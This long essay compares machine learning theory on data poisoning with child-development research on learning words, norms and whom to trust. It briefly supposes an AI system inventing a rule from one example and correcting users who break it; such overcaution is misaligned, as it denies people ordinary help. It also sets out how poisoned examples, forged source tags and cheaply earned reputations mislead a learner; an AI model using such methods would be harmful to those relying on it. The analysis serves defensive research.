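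When data are scarce relative to the model's parameters, each parameter has only a handful of good examples. Most parameters meet no poison. A share proportional to η meets a bad example with too little good data to outweigh it, and each of those ends up wrong by about c, which is a squared error of c². Leaving out constants, the added error is

c^(−q) + η·c²

The c^(−q) term is the signal lost to clipping, and η·c² is the damage from poison. Raising c reduces the loss of signal and increases the damage. At the best c, the added error is proportional to η^(q/(q+2)).

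When there is plenty of data, each parameter has many good examples and a small share of bad ones, so the bad ones shift it by only about η·c. The added error is then (c^(−(q−1)) + η·c)², and choosing c to minimize this error makes it proportional to η^(2−2/q).

The model requires q to be above 1, since otherwise the average size of an example would be infinite. At q = 2 the exponents are 0.5 for scarce data and 1 for ample data, and the paper's simulations matched both. Removing 99 percent of the poison would then remove 99 percent of the damage when data are ample, but only 90 percent when they are scarce. When q is below about 1.24, the order reverses, and removing the same share of the poison would remove more of the damage when data are scarce.

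Scarcity here means few examples per parameter, not few examples overall. A learner whose prior already settles most questions has less left to fit, so a small dataset might be ample for it. The theory also concerns average error on clean data, not backdoors, and Halder and colleagues need further assumptions to connect it to language model training.

### Attacks on one chosen question

An attacker may target a single case and barely change the learner's average error. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sees both the training set and the question the learner will face, then alters a fraction η of the training examples. The damage depends on the VC dimension d of the learner's set of rules. This measures how flexible the set is, and equals the largest number of yes-or-no questions that the rules can answer in every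 possible combination.

Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022 that if one of the rules is always right, the best possible learner has an error of about d·η. If no rule is perfect, the attacker can force an error about √(d·η) higher than the best rule's. For d = 10 and one altered example in 10,000, the error is 0.1 percent in the first case and 3.2 percentage points above the best rule's in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms.

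A good prior helps against such attacks if it shrinks d without excluding the right rule. When some rule is perfect, the number of clean examples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to d, so a learner with a hundredth of the d needs a hundredth of the examples. If an efficient and an inefficient learner each get only as many examples as they need, one altered example does about equal harm to both. Its share of the efficient learner's data is a hundred times larger, but that learner's d is a hundred times smaller. If both get the same large dataset, the altered example does about a hundredth as much harm to the efficient learner.

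When no rule is perfect, a learner also needs to be stable, meaning that its output changes little when a few examples change. Suppose the waiter has to guess whether the next guest wants still or sparkling water, and his 10,000 past orders came from guests who were equally likely to want either. If he always goes with the majority, an attacker who knows what the guest wants can alter 100 orders and make him wrong about 98 percent of the time. He could instead guess "sparkling" with a probability that rises evenly from 0, when 40 percent of past orders were sparkling, to 1, when 60 percent were. Altering 100 orders then changes that probability by at most five percentage points. The drawback is that he guesses right up to 2.5 percentage points less often when nobody interferes.

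The learner that Chornomaz and colleagues built also uses randomness, picking each rule with a probability that grows exponentially with how well the rule fits the data. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting how much any single record can affect a result. The protection weakens as the number of altered examples grows. If one altered example can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1.01, a hundred can multiply it by up to 2.7.

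Stability conflicts with learning about rare cases, because a learner that no single example can change can't memorise a case it sees only once. Feldman cites networks that read house numbers in street photographs with 92.8 percent accuracy after ordinary training, but 82.7 percent after training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example. He adds that accuracy falls more for less common groups. A perfectly stable waiter would not learn the wrong lesson from one mistaken scolding, but he also would not learn from one correct example of a family with a toddler.

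### Turning efficiency into a defence

Voting can make an efficient learner more stable. A developer splits the training examples into separate groups, trains one model on each, and uses the majority's answer, so a bad example can spoil only one model. If the learner needs 1,000 examples, a dataset of 10,000 is enough for ten models, and five bad examples could tie the vote. If it needs only 100, the same dataset is enough for 100 models, and an attacker would need about 50 bad examples to tie the vote.

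Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that no defence can do much better. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples, the number of bad ones any defence can tolerate is at most proportional to N/n. They proved this only for some simple tasks. They also made image classifiers more data-efficient by training them on altered copies of each picture. Combined with voting, this doubled the amount of poisoning the classifiers could provably withstand on one benchmark and tripled it on another, with no loss of accuracy.

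This protection requires far more data than the learner needs. If developers use the learner's efficiency to train on only 100 examples, there is only one model, so there can be no vote. Voting also works badly for rare cases. If the waiter's lessons include only one family with a toddler, only one of the models is trained on that example, and the others may outvote it.

### Attacks that more data cannot fix

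Some poisoning defeats every learner, however large the dataset. The waiter's two rules for bringing the bill disagree only at the one table in a hundred with a tired toddler. Suppose an attacker replaces a fraction η of his lessons with staged ones that show such a family and give the wrong advice. Honest lessons about these families then make up 0.01·(1 − η) of the total, and false ones make up η. The two are equal when η is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99 percent. At that point the lessons look the same whichever rule is right, so the waiter can only use his prior to choose between them.

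This is an instance of a theorem by Kearns and Li, which Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. No learner can guarantee an error below ε once an attacker corrupts a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. Random mistakes do far less harm. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, below one half, the right rule still disagrees with fewer labels on average than any other rule, so a learner can find it given enough examples.

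An attacker can make a learner less accurate using only correctly labeled examples. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) let an adversary look at a random dataset and add correctly labeled examples to it. For every learning method known to achieve the best possible error on clean random data, they found additions that make it do worse than that. One such method ends up wrong a quarter of the time on a very simple set of rules. Choosing any rule that fits all the examples is slightly less efficient on clean data, but it keeps its guarantee however many examples the adversary adds, because correctly labeled examples never contradict the right rule. Checking the examples one by one would reveal no errors, so a developer who inspects a small dataset must also ask who selected it.

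### What the theorems leave out

These results count wrong answers and assume that every question has a right one. A lesson about values can also change behavior in situations unlike the original example. If a manager tells the waiter to hurry one table out, the waiter might conclude that this table was an exception, or that guests' wishes don't matter. Someone could count his mistakes at similar tables in either case, but only the second conclusion changes what he is trying to do everywhere. The theorems don't predict which conclusion a learner will draw, so they don't show how much one bad example will affect behavior in different situations.

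Most of them also ignore where examples come from. A waiter who catches his colleague in one lie can discount everything else the colleague tells him. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves that a learner keeping track of sources can still approach the best rule as data accumulate, provided attackers control fewer than half of the sources. It can't do this when the same fraction of a single mixed dataset is corrupt. But each source has to supply more and more examples, and adding sources doesn't necessarily help. A learner with one example from each of ten strangers has little basis for deciding whom to believe unless, like a child, it has other knowledge about who deserves trust.

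## How children learn words and norms from a few examples

Children learn a lot from very few examples, which is possible only if they start with a suitable prior. Psychologists have studied this most closely with words, where they can count the examples and test what a child infers from them. A new word poses the same problem as the manager's lessons in the restaurant, because every example fits several rules. An adult who points at a Dalmatian called Max and says "dog" could mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals or Max himself.

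### Three Dalmatians

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) proposed that learners weigh each possible meaning by how plausible it was beforehand and by how well it explains the particular examples. The second part rests on what they call the size principle. If a speaker picks examples at random from everything the word covers, then the probability of seeing any particular n examples that fit a meaning h is

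(1/size(h))^n

where size(h) is the number of things the word would cover.

Suppose a tenth of all dogs are Dalmatians, and an adult calls one Dalmatian a "fep". That example is ten times as likely if "fep" means Dalmatian as if it means dog. After three Dalmatians, the factor is 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. None of the three rules out "dog", but if the word meant dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples were Dalmatians. The learner's prior also matters. A learner who starts out favouring "dog" by 20 to 1, because people say "dog" more often than they name a breed, still favours it by 2 to 1 after one Dalmatian, but favours "Dalmatian" by 50 to 1 after three.

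Xu and Tenenbaum tested this on two groups of 36 children aged between three and a half and five. The children helped a puppet, Mr. Frog, who spoke another language and wanted his feps. In the second experiment, the researcher showed some children a single toy and named it three times. Others saw three toys, each named once. A learner that only counted how often a word and a kind of object occur together would treat these the same. The researcher then held up other toys and asked whether each was a fep. These are the shares of toys the children accepted, averaged over sets of animals, vegetables and vehicles, with the animals as the example:

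| What the child saw | Other terriers | Other dogs | Other animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One terrier, named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Three terriers | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Three kinds of dog | 94% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 94% | 88% | 62% |

Seeing two more terriers called feps was enough to make the children almost stop using the word for other dogs, though nobody had told them those dogs weren't feps.

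### Who chose the examples

The factor of 1,000 applies only if someone who knows the word chose the examples to show what it means. Suppose the child instead picks up three Dalmatians and asks if each one is a "fep". The answers will all be yes whether "fep" means Dalmatian or dog, so they don't change the odds.

In a second study from 2007, described in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016), Xu and Tenenbaum also tested whether it matters who picks the examples. All 24 children saw three examples of the same narrow kind. For some, a teacher had picked the examples, while others had picked two of the three themselves. The children more often concluded that the word meant only that kind when the teacher had picked. The effect size was 1.21, where 0.5 counts as medium, but with so few children the true value could have been anywhere from 0.19 to 2.23.

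Lewis and Frank repeated the adult version of the experiment five times with nearly 1,200 participants. All five effects were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Pooling these results with the originals gave an effect size of 0.53, about a third of the first estimate for adults. So people take into account who chose the examples, but much less reliably than the mathematical model predicts.

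Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy with several functions. Children who had watched a knowledgeable teacher demonstrate one function discovered fewer of the others than children who had seen the same function revealed by accident. The children who were taught seem to have reasoned that if the teacher had known of other functions, she would have demonstrated them too.

Critics have also questioned the basic finding that people generalize a word more narrowly after three examples than after one. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) argued that this effect comes from memory and attention, since people who see three Dalmatians side by side compare them and remember their spots. When they showed adults the pictures one at a time, the effect reversed. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 online experiments with 50 adults each. The effect was large in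 all six experiments where people saw the single example first, whether the pictures appeared together or in turn. It vanished or reversed in the six where they saw the three examples first, probably because they no longer treated the later, single example as the only one. The size principle survives this challenge, at least in adults, though the order of the examples can hide its effect.

A learner that assumes its teacher chose each example deliberately treats whatever the teacher leaves out as evidence. This works well with a careful teacher, but it misleads the learner when the teacher used whatever examples were convenient. If a family teaches a toddler the word "dog" using only its three Dalmatians, the toddler may conclude that the word means a spotted animal. AI developers often train on whatever data they have, and a system that made the same assumption would treat accidental gaps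 in that data as evidence of what the developers intended.

The principle is also weakest in the cases that matter most for alignment, where two rules almost always agree. The waiter's two rules for bringing the bill differ at only one table in a hundred. After five lessons at tables where the guests asked, the principle favours the wrong rule, "when they ask", because it is narrower, but only by 1.05 to 1.

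### Picking the right object and remembering the word

A child who correctly guesses what a new word means may not remember it minutes later. In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) showed two-year-olds two familiar objects and one unfamiliar one, and asked for the "roke". The children picked the unfamiliar object 69 percent of the time, according to *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping* (Kucker and Samuelson, 2010). Five minutes later, when asked to find the roke among three equally new objects, they did no better than chance. In a shorter version with one new word, 12 of 20 children chose correctly at first, but only three of those 12 did so again after the break.

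Kucker and Samuelson then tested whether preparing the children helped. Some played briefly with the unfamiliar objects before anyone named them, and 10 of the 13 who then picked the right object still remembered the word after five minutes. Others heard the new words beforehand, and only 6 of 18 remembered, the rate expected from guessing. The first group might have been reaching for a favourite toy, so the researchers repeated the test with toys the children had not preferred, and 10 of 14 remembered.

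Older children sometimes retain a word for much longer. In an experiment by Carey and Bartlett (1978), an adult asked preschoolers for "the chromium tray, not the blue one", when the only two trays were blue and olive green. About half remembered something of the word's meaning five weeks later. But they had heard the word while setting up for a snack, a familiar routine that gave them plenty of context to connect it with. Carey proposed that a fast first guess begins a much slower learning process.

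The two-year-olds need little more than elimination to make their first guess. A child who knows which objects are the block and the cup can work out that the roke is the third one. Language models can make the same kind of inference in context. So some of the best-known evidence for children's speed concerns a kind of learning that machines already do quickly, and comparisons with fine-tuning should use what children retain. Similarly, if a machine that keeps learning behaves well straight after a correction, its developers still have to check later whether the correction lasted.

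### Rules from a single action

Norms are harder to study than words because a child who does what everyone else does may only be copying a habit. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, distinguish expecting that people will do something from thinking that they ought to. They prefer protest as evidence of the second. If a child with no stake in a game objects when a puppet plays it differently, the child probably thinks the puppet has done something wrong. Silence is harder to interpret, since the child might be shy.

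In early experiments of this kind, adults taught two- and three-year-olds simple games with new objects, using phrases such as "this is the way it goes". Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2010) removed such phrases in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*. They also varied whether the adult behaved like a teacher and seemed to be doing something familiar. Three-year-olds inferred a norm without any teaching, as long as the adult treated the action as familiar.

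In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), an adult performed an action once, without saying or doing anything to suggest a rule. Three-year-olds still inferred one, and intervened when somebody else "broke" it. Schmidt and colleagues call children of this age "promiscuous normativists". According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's announcement, *Children overeagerly seeking social rules*, children infer norms "where adults see none".

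Children learn norms quickly and infer false ones for the same reason. An adult may do something on a whim, out of habit or because it is the proper way, and the action looks the same in each case. To learn a norm from one action, a child has to favor the last explanation, which will be wrong whenever the adult acted on a whim or out of habit. Suppose one in five of the new actions a child sees reflects a norm. A child who assumes that all of them do will miss no norms, but four out of five of the rules the child infers will be false. A child who waits to see someone scolded will infer far fewer false rules but learn the real ones more slowly.

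A three-year-old's imaginary rules do little harm, since the worst outcome is usually that the child scolds a puppet. An AI system with the same tendency could do more damage. If a developer once demonstrated a polite refusal to discuss a competitor's product, the system might conclude that nobody should discuss it and begin correcting users who did. This could happen even if nobody planted the rule and the data contained no mistakes. Developers could guard against it by showing the same task done in several acceptable ways, because variation that nobody objects to is evidence against a norm. But this takes more examples, which offsets some of the gain in sample efficiency.

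### How far a rule reaches

A child who infers that a rule exists must still work out how broad it is. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), applied the size principle to this problem. Suppose a child sees three people scolded for dropping litter. The rule might forbid only dropping litter, or it might also forbid walking past litter and leaving it there. If a third of the breaches of the broader rule involve dropping litter, three scoldings for dropping it favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1. In experiments, adults tended to infer a rule against acting when every example showed someone acting, and a broader rule when some examples showed people allowing the outcome. Nichols and colleagues conclude that the common moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it could come from ordinary inference, without an innate moral grammar.

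A rule's scope also includes whom it applies to. In *Rational Learners and Parochial Norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed adults and children aged five to eight how members of unfamiliar groups broke a new rule, then asked whether the rule applied to one group or to both. If the groups are the same size and would break a shared rule equally often, four random violations that all come from one group are 16 times as likely under a rule for that group alone as under a rule for both. Adults and seven- and eight-year-olds were sensitive to such evidence, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless. Adults and children both chose the wider scope more often than a model with no prior preference would.

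The younger children's tendency to assume that rules are for everyone partly explains why three-year-olds correct strangers. It also makes their mistakes fairly predictable, so an adult who knows about it can tell them when a rule isn't for everyone. Developers would similarly need to know how broadly a machine applies a rule when the examples leave its scope open.

### Natural pedagogy

Psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra offer another explanation of how children learn so much from one demonstration. Their theory of natural pedagogy holds that humans evolved to teach and to recognise teaching. Adults make eye contact, call a baby by name and speak in a sing-song voice, and babies respond by expecting to learn something general. A baby who sees an adult smile at a toy might normally conclude that this adult likes it. If the adult first catches the baby's eye, the baby is more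 likely to conclude that the toy is good and that others will think so too. The signal would let the baby learn from one example what might otherwise take many, because the baby would assume that the example is representative.

The experiments on norms count against the strongest version of this theory, because three-year-olds inferred general rules without any such signal. Butler and colleagues (2015) suggest that teaching signals strengthen a general inference but aren't necessary for it. Defenders can reply that the theory is mainly about babies. By three, children may have had so much teaching that they expect to learn something general from almost anything an adult does. A rival explanation of the results with babies is that eye contact and a lively voice hold their attention, and they learn more only because they are watching.

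A machine could use this kind of signal whether or not babies do. Developers could mark a few examples as general lessons and leave the rest as ordinary evidence. A learner that trusted the mark would need fewer examples, but anyone who could forge the mark could teach it a false rule with equally few.

### Where children's priors come from

Part of the prior comes from experience. After seeing one example, adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's study extended a new word to 76 percent of the other objects in the same everyday category, such as other dogs, while children extended it to only 31 to 40 percent. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people acquire this preference for everyday categories as they find out how words usually work. Other expectations appear early. According to the studies that Schmidt and Rakoczy review, infants around their first birthday expect different people to use the same names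 for objects but don't expect them to share tastes. This expectation keeps a child from mistaking one person's preference for a convention. It could be innate, or infants could learn it from a year of watching people.

Steven Byrnes puts much more weight on what is innate. He distinguishes the concept of altruism, which anybody can learn from a dictionary, from the inborn drives that make people find altruistic acts rewarding. He places these drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and argues that good values need both the drives and a suitable upbringing. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results, which suggests that upbringing alone is not enough. Upbringing still matters, since people from different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life.

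A chimpanzee raised by people doesn't become a considerate adult, but it lacks human social drives, human language and much of the human ability to learn. Its failure therefore doesn't show which of these differences is responsible. The experiments with children can't settle this either, because nearly every child in them has both human drives and years of human company.

Some accounts stress culture because norms differ so much between societies. No gene could specify how to queue in a grocery shop, so children must learn the content of most norms from the people around them. Accounts that stress general inference, such as Nichols's, add that children could work out how broadly those norms apply with the same reasoning they use for words. Both kinds of account allow for innate drives but give them a smaller role.

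The accounts differ most over a machine that learns as fast as a child but has none of a child's drives. If Byrnes is right, it could grasp a norm from one example and still have no reason to follow it. More examples would teach it more about the norm but wouldn't make it care, so developers would have to build in something like a child's drives or shape its goals in another way. Byrnes favours research on both. He would leave out some human drives, such as the pleasure people take in others' misfortune, and he expects scientists to understand human social drives only in part. A machine built on that partial understanding would differ from people so much that we couldn't infer from their good behaviour that it would behave well too.

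If culture supplies most of the prior, pretraining on human text might provide much of what the machine needs. If children rely mostly on general inference, the priority is to choose examples well and make sure the machine considers the same candidate rules as people do. Both accounts are better at explaining how a learner discovers the rules than why it would follow them. The three-year-olds also objected when others broke the rules, though they had nothing obvious to gain, and this is the part of the evidence that best fits Byrnes's view.

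In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), an essay for *The Humanist Review*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik tells three stories about intelligence, involving a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the folk tale of stone soup, a traveller promises to make soup from a stone, and the villagers add everything that gives it flavour. Gopnik has argued in earlier work that language models are a cultural technology, closer to a library than to a child, because they pass on what people have already found out, whereas children explore the world for themselves. On that view, a model's good priors about norms come from people, just as the soup's flavour comes from the villagers. Those priors would serve the model well where people had already written down the answer, and less well in situations that were new to everyone.

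### Children outside the laboratory

All this evidence comes from short sessions with toys, and much of it from small groups. Both groups of children in Xu and Tenenbaum's 2007 paper lived around Boston, and most were white and middle class. The two-year-olds in Kucker and Samuelson's study were all native English speakers. Children elsewhere may get less direct teaching and more practice at learning by watching, which could change both what they infer from one example and how much that depends on who chose it. Most of the children in these studies probably already knew the categories the words stood for, such as dogs and trucks, so they only had to learn new labels. The norms mostly concerned how to handle an object or play a game. A child's protest at a wrong move in a game is not evidence that one example would teach the child to be honest when lying would benefit them.

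These children had already learned a lot before they saw the three terriers. A four-year-old who is awake for twelve hours a day has had about 17,500 waking hours and, at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, has heard about 35 million words. Over those years, other people have also corrected many of the child's mistakes. They laugh when a toddler calls a horse a dog, and explain that Grandma is allowed to eat with her fingers. A fifteen-minute experiment records the child's quick guess but not this correction, so it can't show how much the child's eventual good judgement depends on being corrected.

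## How children resist bad teaching, and when they fail to

The adults who correct a child are sometimes mistaken, and a few of them lie. A child who learned equally from everyone would pick up their mistakes and lies as quickly as their words. Children as young as three avoid some of this by considering who is speaking as well as what they hear. They do this best when they can compare a lesson with what a second speaker says or with their own experience, and they are easy to mislead when they have nothing to compare it with.

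### Whom to believe

In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to two speakers, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them incorrectly. The speakers then gave different names for objects the children didn't know. Children who had consistently identified the reliable or the unreliable speaker preferred the reliable one's names for the new objects.

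Outside the laboratory, few people are always right or always wrong. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, therefore varied how often the speakers made mistakes. Children watched films in which two women named four familiar objects, sometimes making mistakes such as calling a spoon a duck. The women then gave different names for unfamiliar objects, such as a toilet flapper. The researchers tested 41 children in one experiment and 57 in another. The table shows how often the children chose the more accurate woman's name for an unfamiliar object. Guessing would give 50 percent.

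| How often the two women had been right | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (first experiment) | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

The three-year-olds beat chance only when one woman had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that children this age stop trusting anyone who errs once, so they have no basis for choosing between two people who have both erred. Four-year-olds seem to keep count, since they beat chance in every row.

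Part of the younger children's difficulty was telling the women apart. In a 2005 study by Koenig and Harris, three-year-olds had failed even when one speaker was always right and the other always wrong. Pasquini and colleagues made the task easier by giving the women labels such as "the girl with the pink shirt," keeping them in the same seats, and adding a fourth familiar object. The children didn't need to understand why a speaker was wrong. Even those who failed every question testing whether they knew that people can hold false beliefs did better than chance when one woman had a perfect record.

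Two large reviews support the general finding. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) pooled 88 experiments with children aged three to six and found a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant. *How Children Learn From Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) analysed 63 papers on word learning with 6,525 participants. Older children were better at saying who was reliable and at choosing whom to ask, but hardly better at choosing whose word to accept. This complicates Pasquini's result and suggests that the deliberate part of the skill develops most between two and six. But age explained only about 8 percent of the variation in whom children asked.

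Children may also reach the right answer by following crude rules. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that young children expect nice people to be knowledgeable, which a charming liar could exploit. But they also describe children as young as three who went to someone good at naming toys for a toy's name and to someone good at fixing toys for a repair, so children can't be relying on niceness alone.

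### Teachers who leave things out

A teacher can mislead without saying anything false. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes experiments from 2014 in which Hyowon Gweon and colleagues tested whether children notice this. Six- and seven-year-olds played with a toy until they had found everything it did. For some children it had four functions (a wind-up mechanism, lights, a spinning globe and music), and for others it had only the wind-up mechanism. Every child then watched a puppet teacher demonstrate only the wind-up mechanism, and rated his helpfulness from 1 to 20. The children who knew about the other three functions gave him much lower ratings.

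In a second experiment, the teacher then showed one function of a new toy that had four. Children who had already noticed him leaving things out explored the new toy much more thoroughly, which is a sensible way to make up for an unreliable teacher.

Younger children need more help to recognize incomplete teaching. Gweon and Asaba (2018) found in *Order Matters* that 28 six- and seven-year-olds could tell a thorough teacher from one who left things out, whichever they saw first. The 82 four- and five-year-olds could do this only if they saw the thorough teacher first, and so knew what good teaching looked like.

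### What a source's record is worth

Suppose the waiter thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a table wants the bill, which makes the odds 1 to 4. A colleague then tells him that it does. If the colleague is right a fraction r of the time, whether or not the table wants the bill, the waiter should multiply the odds by

r/(1 − r)

For a colleague who is right 60 percent of the time, this factor is 1.5, and the waiter's belief rises from 20 to 27 percent. For one who is right 95 percent of the time, the factor is 19, and his belief rises to 83 percent. It would take eight of the 60 percent colleagues, judging independently, to move him at least as far as the 95 percent colleague does.

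A learner that knows how reliable its sources are can therefore learn quickly from good ones without giving bad ones as much influence. In the earlier calculation of how long guests like to stay, the spiteful colleague's lie counted as much as any honest report. A waiter who knew the colleague's record would have given the lie less weight.

The waiter learns nothing from a colleague who is right half the time. He can learn as much from one who is right only 5 percent of the time as from one who is right 95 percent of the time, provided he believes the opposite of what the less accurate one says.

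### Trusting speech too much

Three-year-olds can learn to go against a source that is always wrong, but apparently not when the source is a person talking. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, hid a sticker in one of two places. An experimenter then either told the child it was in the other place or put an arrow there. At first, every child looked where the experimenter had indicated. Those who saw the arrow quickly learned to search in the opposite place, while those who heard her say it kept believing her. A general trust in people can't explain the difference, since an adult misled both groups.

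*Living in a digital ecology*, a study of three- and four-year-olds, found a similar contrast. The children trusted or distrusted robots and voice assistants according to how accurate the devices had been, but tended to trust people even after hearing them make mistakes.

These results seem to conflict with Pasquini's, in which three-year-olds stopped trusting a woman after one error. One difference is that the children in Pasquini's study always had a second speaker to believe, while those in Jaswal's heard only one and had to act against what she said without anyone else's word to support them. The bias does little harm to a child whose family is mostly honest, and a child who doubted every statement would learn language very slowly.

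### Copying useless actions

Children also copy actions that plainly achieve nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. Lyons, Young and Keil tried hard to stop children from doing this in *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007). They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot pointless actions. An experimenter would tap a plastic jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then praise the child for saying that the feather was unnecessary.

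The experimenter next opened a transparent puzzle box, cage or dome to get a toy turtle, again mixing useful and useless steps. He told the child to get the turtle out "however you want" and left the room. Many children repeated the useless steps. Compared with children who had never watched him, their odds of doing so were 147 times as high for the box, 22 times for the cage and 5 times for the dome. Children who did best in the training copied as much as the rest.

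The effect persisted through two further attempts to remove it. In one, the experimenter said the study was over and asked the child, as a favour, to check quickly whether the turtles were back in place. Copying fell for the box but not significantly for the other two objects. In the other, the experimenter warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out. They copied about as often as children who were not warned.

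Lyons and colleagues argue that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how an object works. They tested this using a toy with two halves. The adult performed a useless action on one half, and a turtle was inside the other. Children copied the action much more when a connector joined the halves than when there was a gap between them. A child who believes that objects must touch to affect each other can't believe that acting on one half affects the other across a gap. So a firm enough prior protected the children from copying the useless action, which training and warnings had failed to do.

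This explanation doesn't cover every case. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects that left little to work out. The children still copied useless actions, and the older ones did so more. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes a similar test on zoo visitors who didn't know they were in an experiment. Most of them, both children and adults, copied the pointless steps of a stranger who had opened a transparent box once and walked away. Three-year-olds infer norms from a single action, so children might copy these steps because they think they are the proper way to open the box.

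So resistance to copying useless actions doesn't seem to improve with age, unlike the ability to judge speakers. Children also don't always consider whom they are copying. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), they copied kind and unkind people equally until they learned that there was more than one way to do the task, and then preferred to copy the kind ones.

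### The cost of direct teaching

Good teaching can also lead children to discover less on their own. Bonawitz and colleagues gave 85 children aged four and five a toy that squeaked, lit up, played music and contained a hidden mirror. Children whom an adult had shown how to make it squeak discovered 0.72 of the other three functions on average, compared with 1.2 for those who saw it squeak as if by accident and 1.15 for those who saw no demonstration.

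The taught children's reasoning was sound. Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to have one function or four, and that a knowledgeable teacher would stop after showing one of four only a tenth of the time. After seeing one function, the child should put the chance that the toy has more at 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. If something interrupts the teacher after the first function, the child would see only one whether the toy had one or four, so the chance stays at 50 percent. Bonawitz and colleagues also tested this case, and when the adult broke off, saying that she had forgotten to write something down, the children found an average of 1.3 of the other functions.

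In a second experiment, 64 children either had the lesson themselves or watched from two metres away. Those who overheard the adult teaching another child found 0.75 other functions on average, close to the 0.50 found by those she taught directly. Those who overheard her teaching a parent found 1.31. The children apparently assumed that a lesson for another child would suit them too, while a lesson for an adult might leave out what adults already know.

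*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025) narrows the claim. It found that instruction reduced what preschoolers discovered about a toy only when the adult also demonstrated one of its functions. When children found the function themselves and the adult then encouraged them, they explored it more deeply without neglecting the rest of the toy.

AI developers could use the same remedy as the interrupted lesson and tell a system that its examples are incomplete. This would work only if the system took the warning into account, which the children in Lyons's study could not do with the warning they were given.

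### What a machine would need

To weigh sources as a four-year-old does, a machine would have to know who produced each example, remember how often each source had been right, and notice when one source impersonated another. Ordinary pretraining encourages little of this, because much of the text has no clear author and the training rewards a model as much for predicting a liar's next word as for predicting an honest person's.

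Models can nevertheless learn to favour some sources. In *Implicit Meta-learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) made up aliases for famous people and fine-tuned a model on statements about whom each alias referred to, along with questions and answers about those people. They put one random tag on statements that agreed with the answers and another on statements that contradicted them. When they then trained the model on new tagged statements without any answers to check them against, it made more use of those with the reliable tag.

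In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of its text for most of pretraining. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then needed a third less data to match ordinary training, so information about sources can make a learner more efficient. It can also make forgery easier, since adding a suitable but made-up web address to a prompt improved the model's answers to general-knowledge questions.

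In the restaurant example, suppose an impostor sends one in ten of the messages in the name of the colleague who is right 95 percent of the time, and always says the opposite of the truth. If the waiter knows this, he should multiply the odds by 5.9 instead of 19, which raises his belief to 60 percent instead of 83. If he doesn't know, he will be far too confident. An attacker could also open eight accounts and pass off one opinion as eight independent ones. Digital signatures can verify who sent a message, but not whether it is true. The experiments with children provide little evidence about impersonation, because the women in Pasquini's study kept the same shirts and seats throughout.

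An attacker may not need a false name if a good reputation is easy to earn. A learner with no prior opinion about a source can use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the source's reliability as (c + 1)/(n + 2) after c correct statements out of n. Eighteen correct statements out of eighteen give 95 percent. An attacker could make eighteen true statements that are easy to check and then tell a lie, and the learner would multiply its odds that the lie is true by 19. After the learner caught the lie, its estimate of the attacker's reliability would fall only to about 90 percent. The three-year-olds' rule of dropping anyone who errs once would be safer here but would also discard most honest sources. Ronfard and Lane (2016) note that people's reliability changes over time, so a learner has to keep revising its judgement, and recent statements should probably count for more.

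The comparison with children is weakest for values. Every child in these experiments could check the speakers against something known, such as the name for a spoon or whether the sticker was there. Corriveau and colleagues note in *Psychological Science* that people also make many claims that nobody can check in this way. Claims about whether a waiter should hurry a table are often of this kind. A source could name every object correctly and still give bad moral advice, and a machine that trusted the advice because the source was right about objects would learn it quickly.

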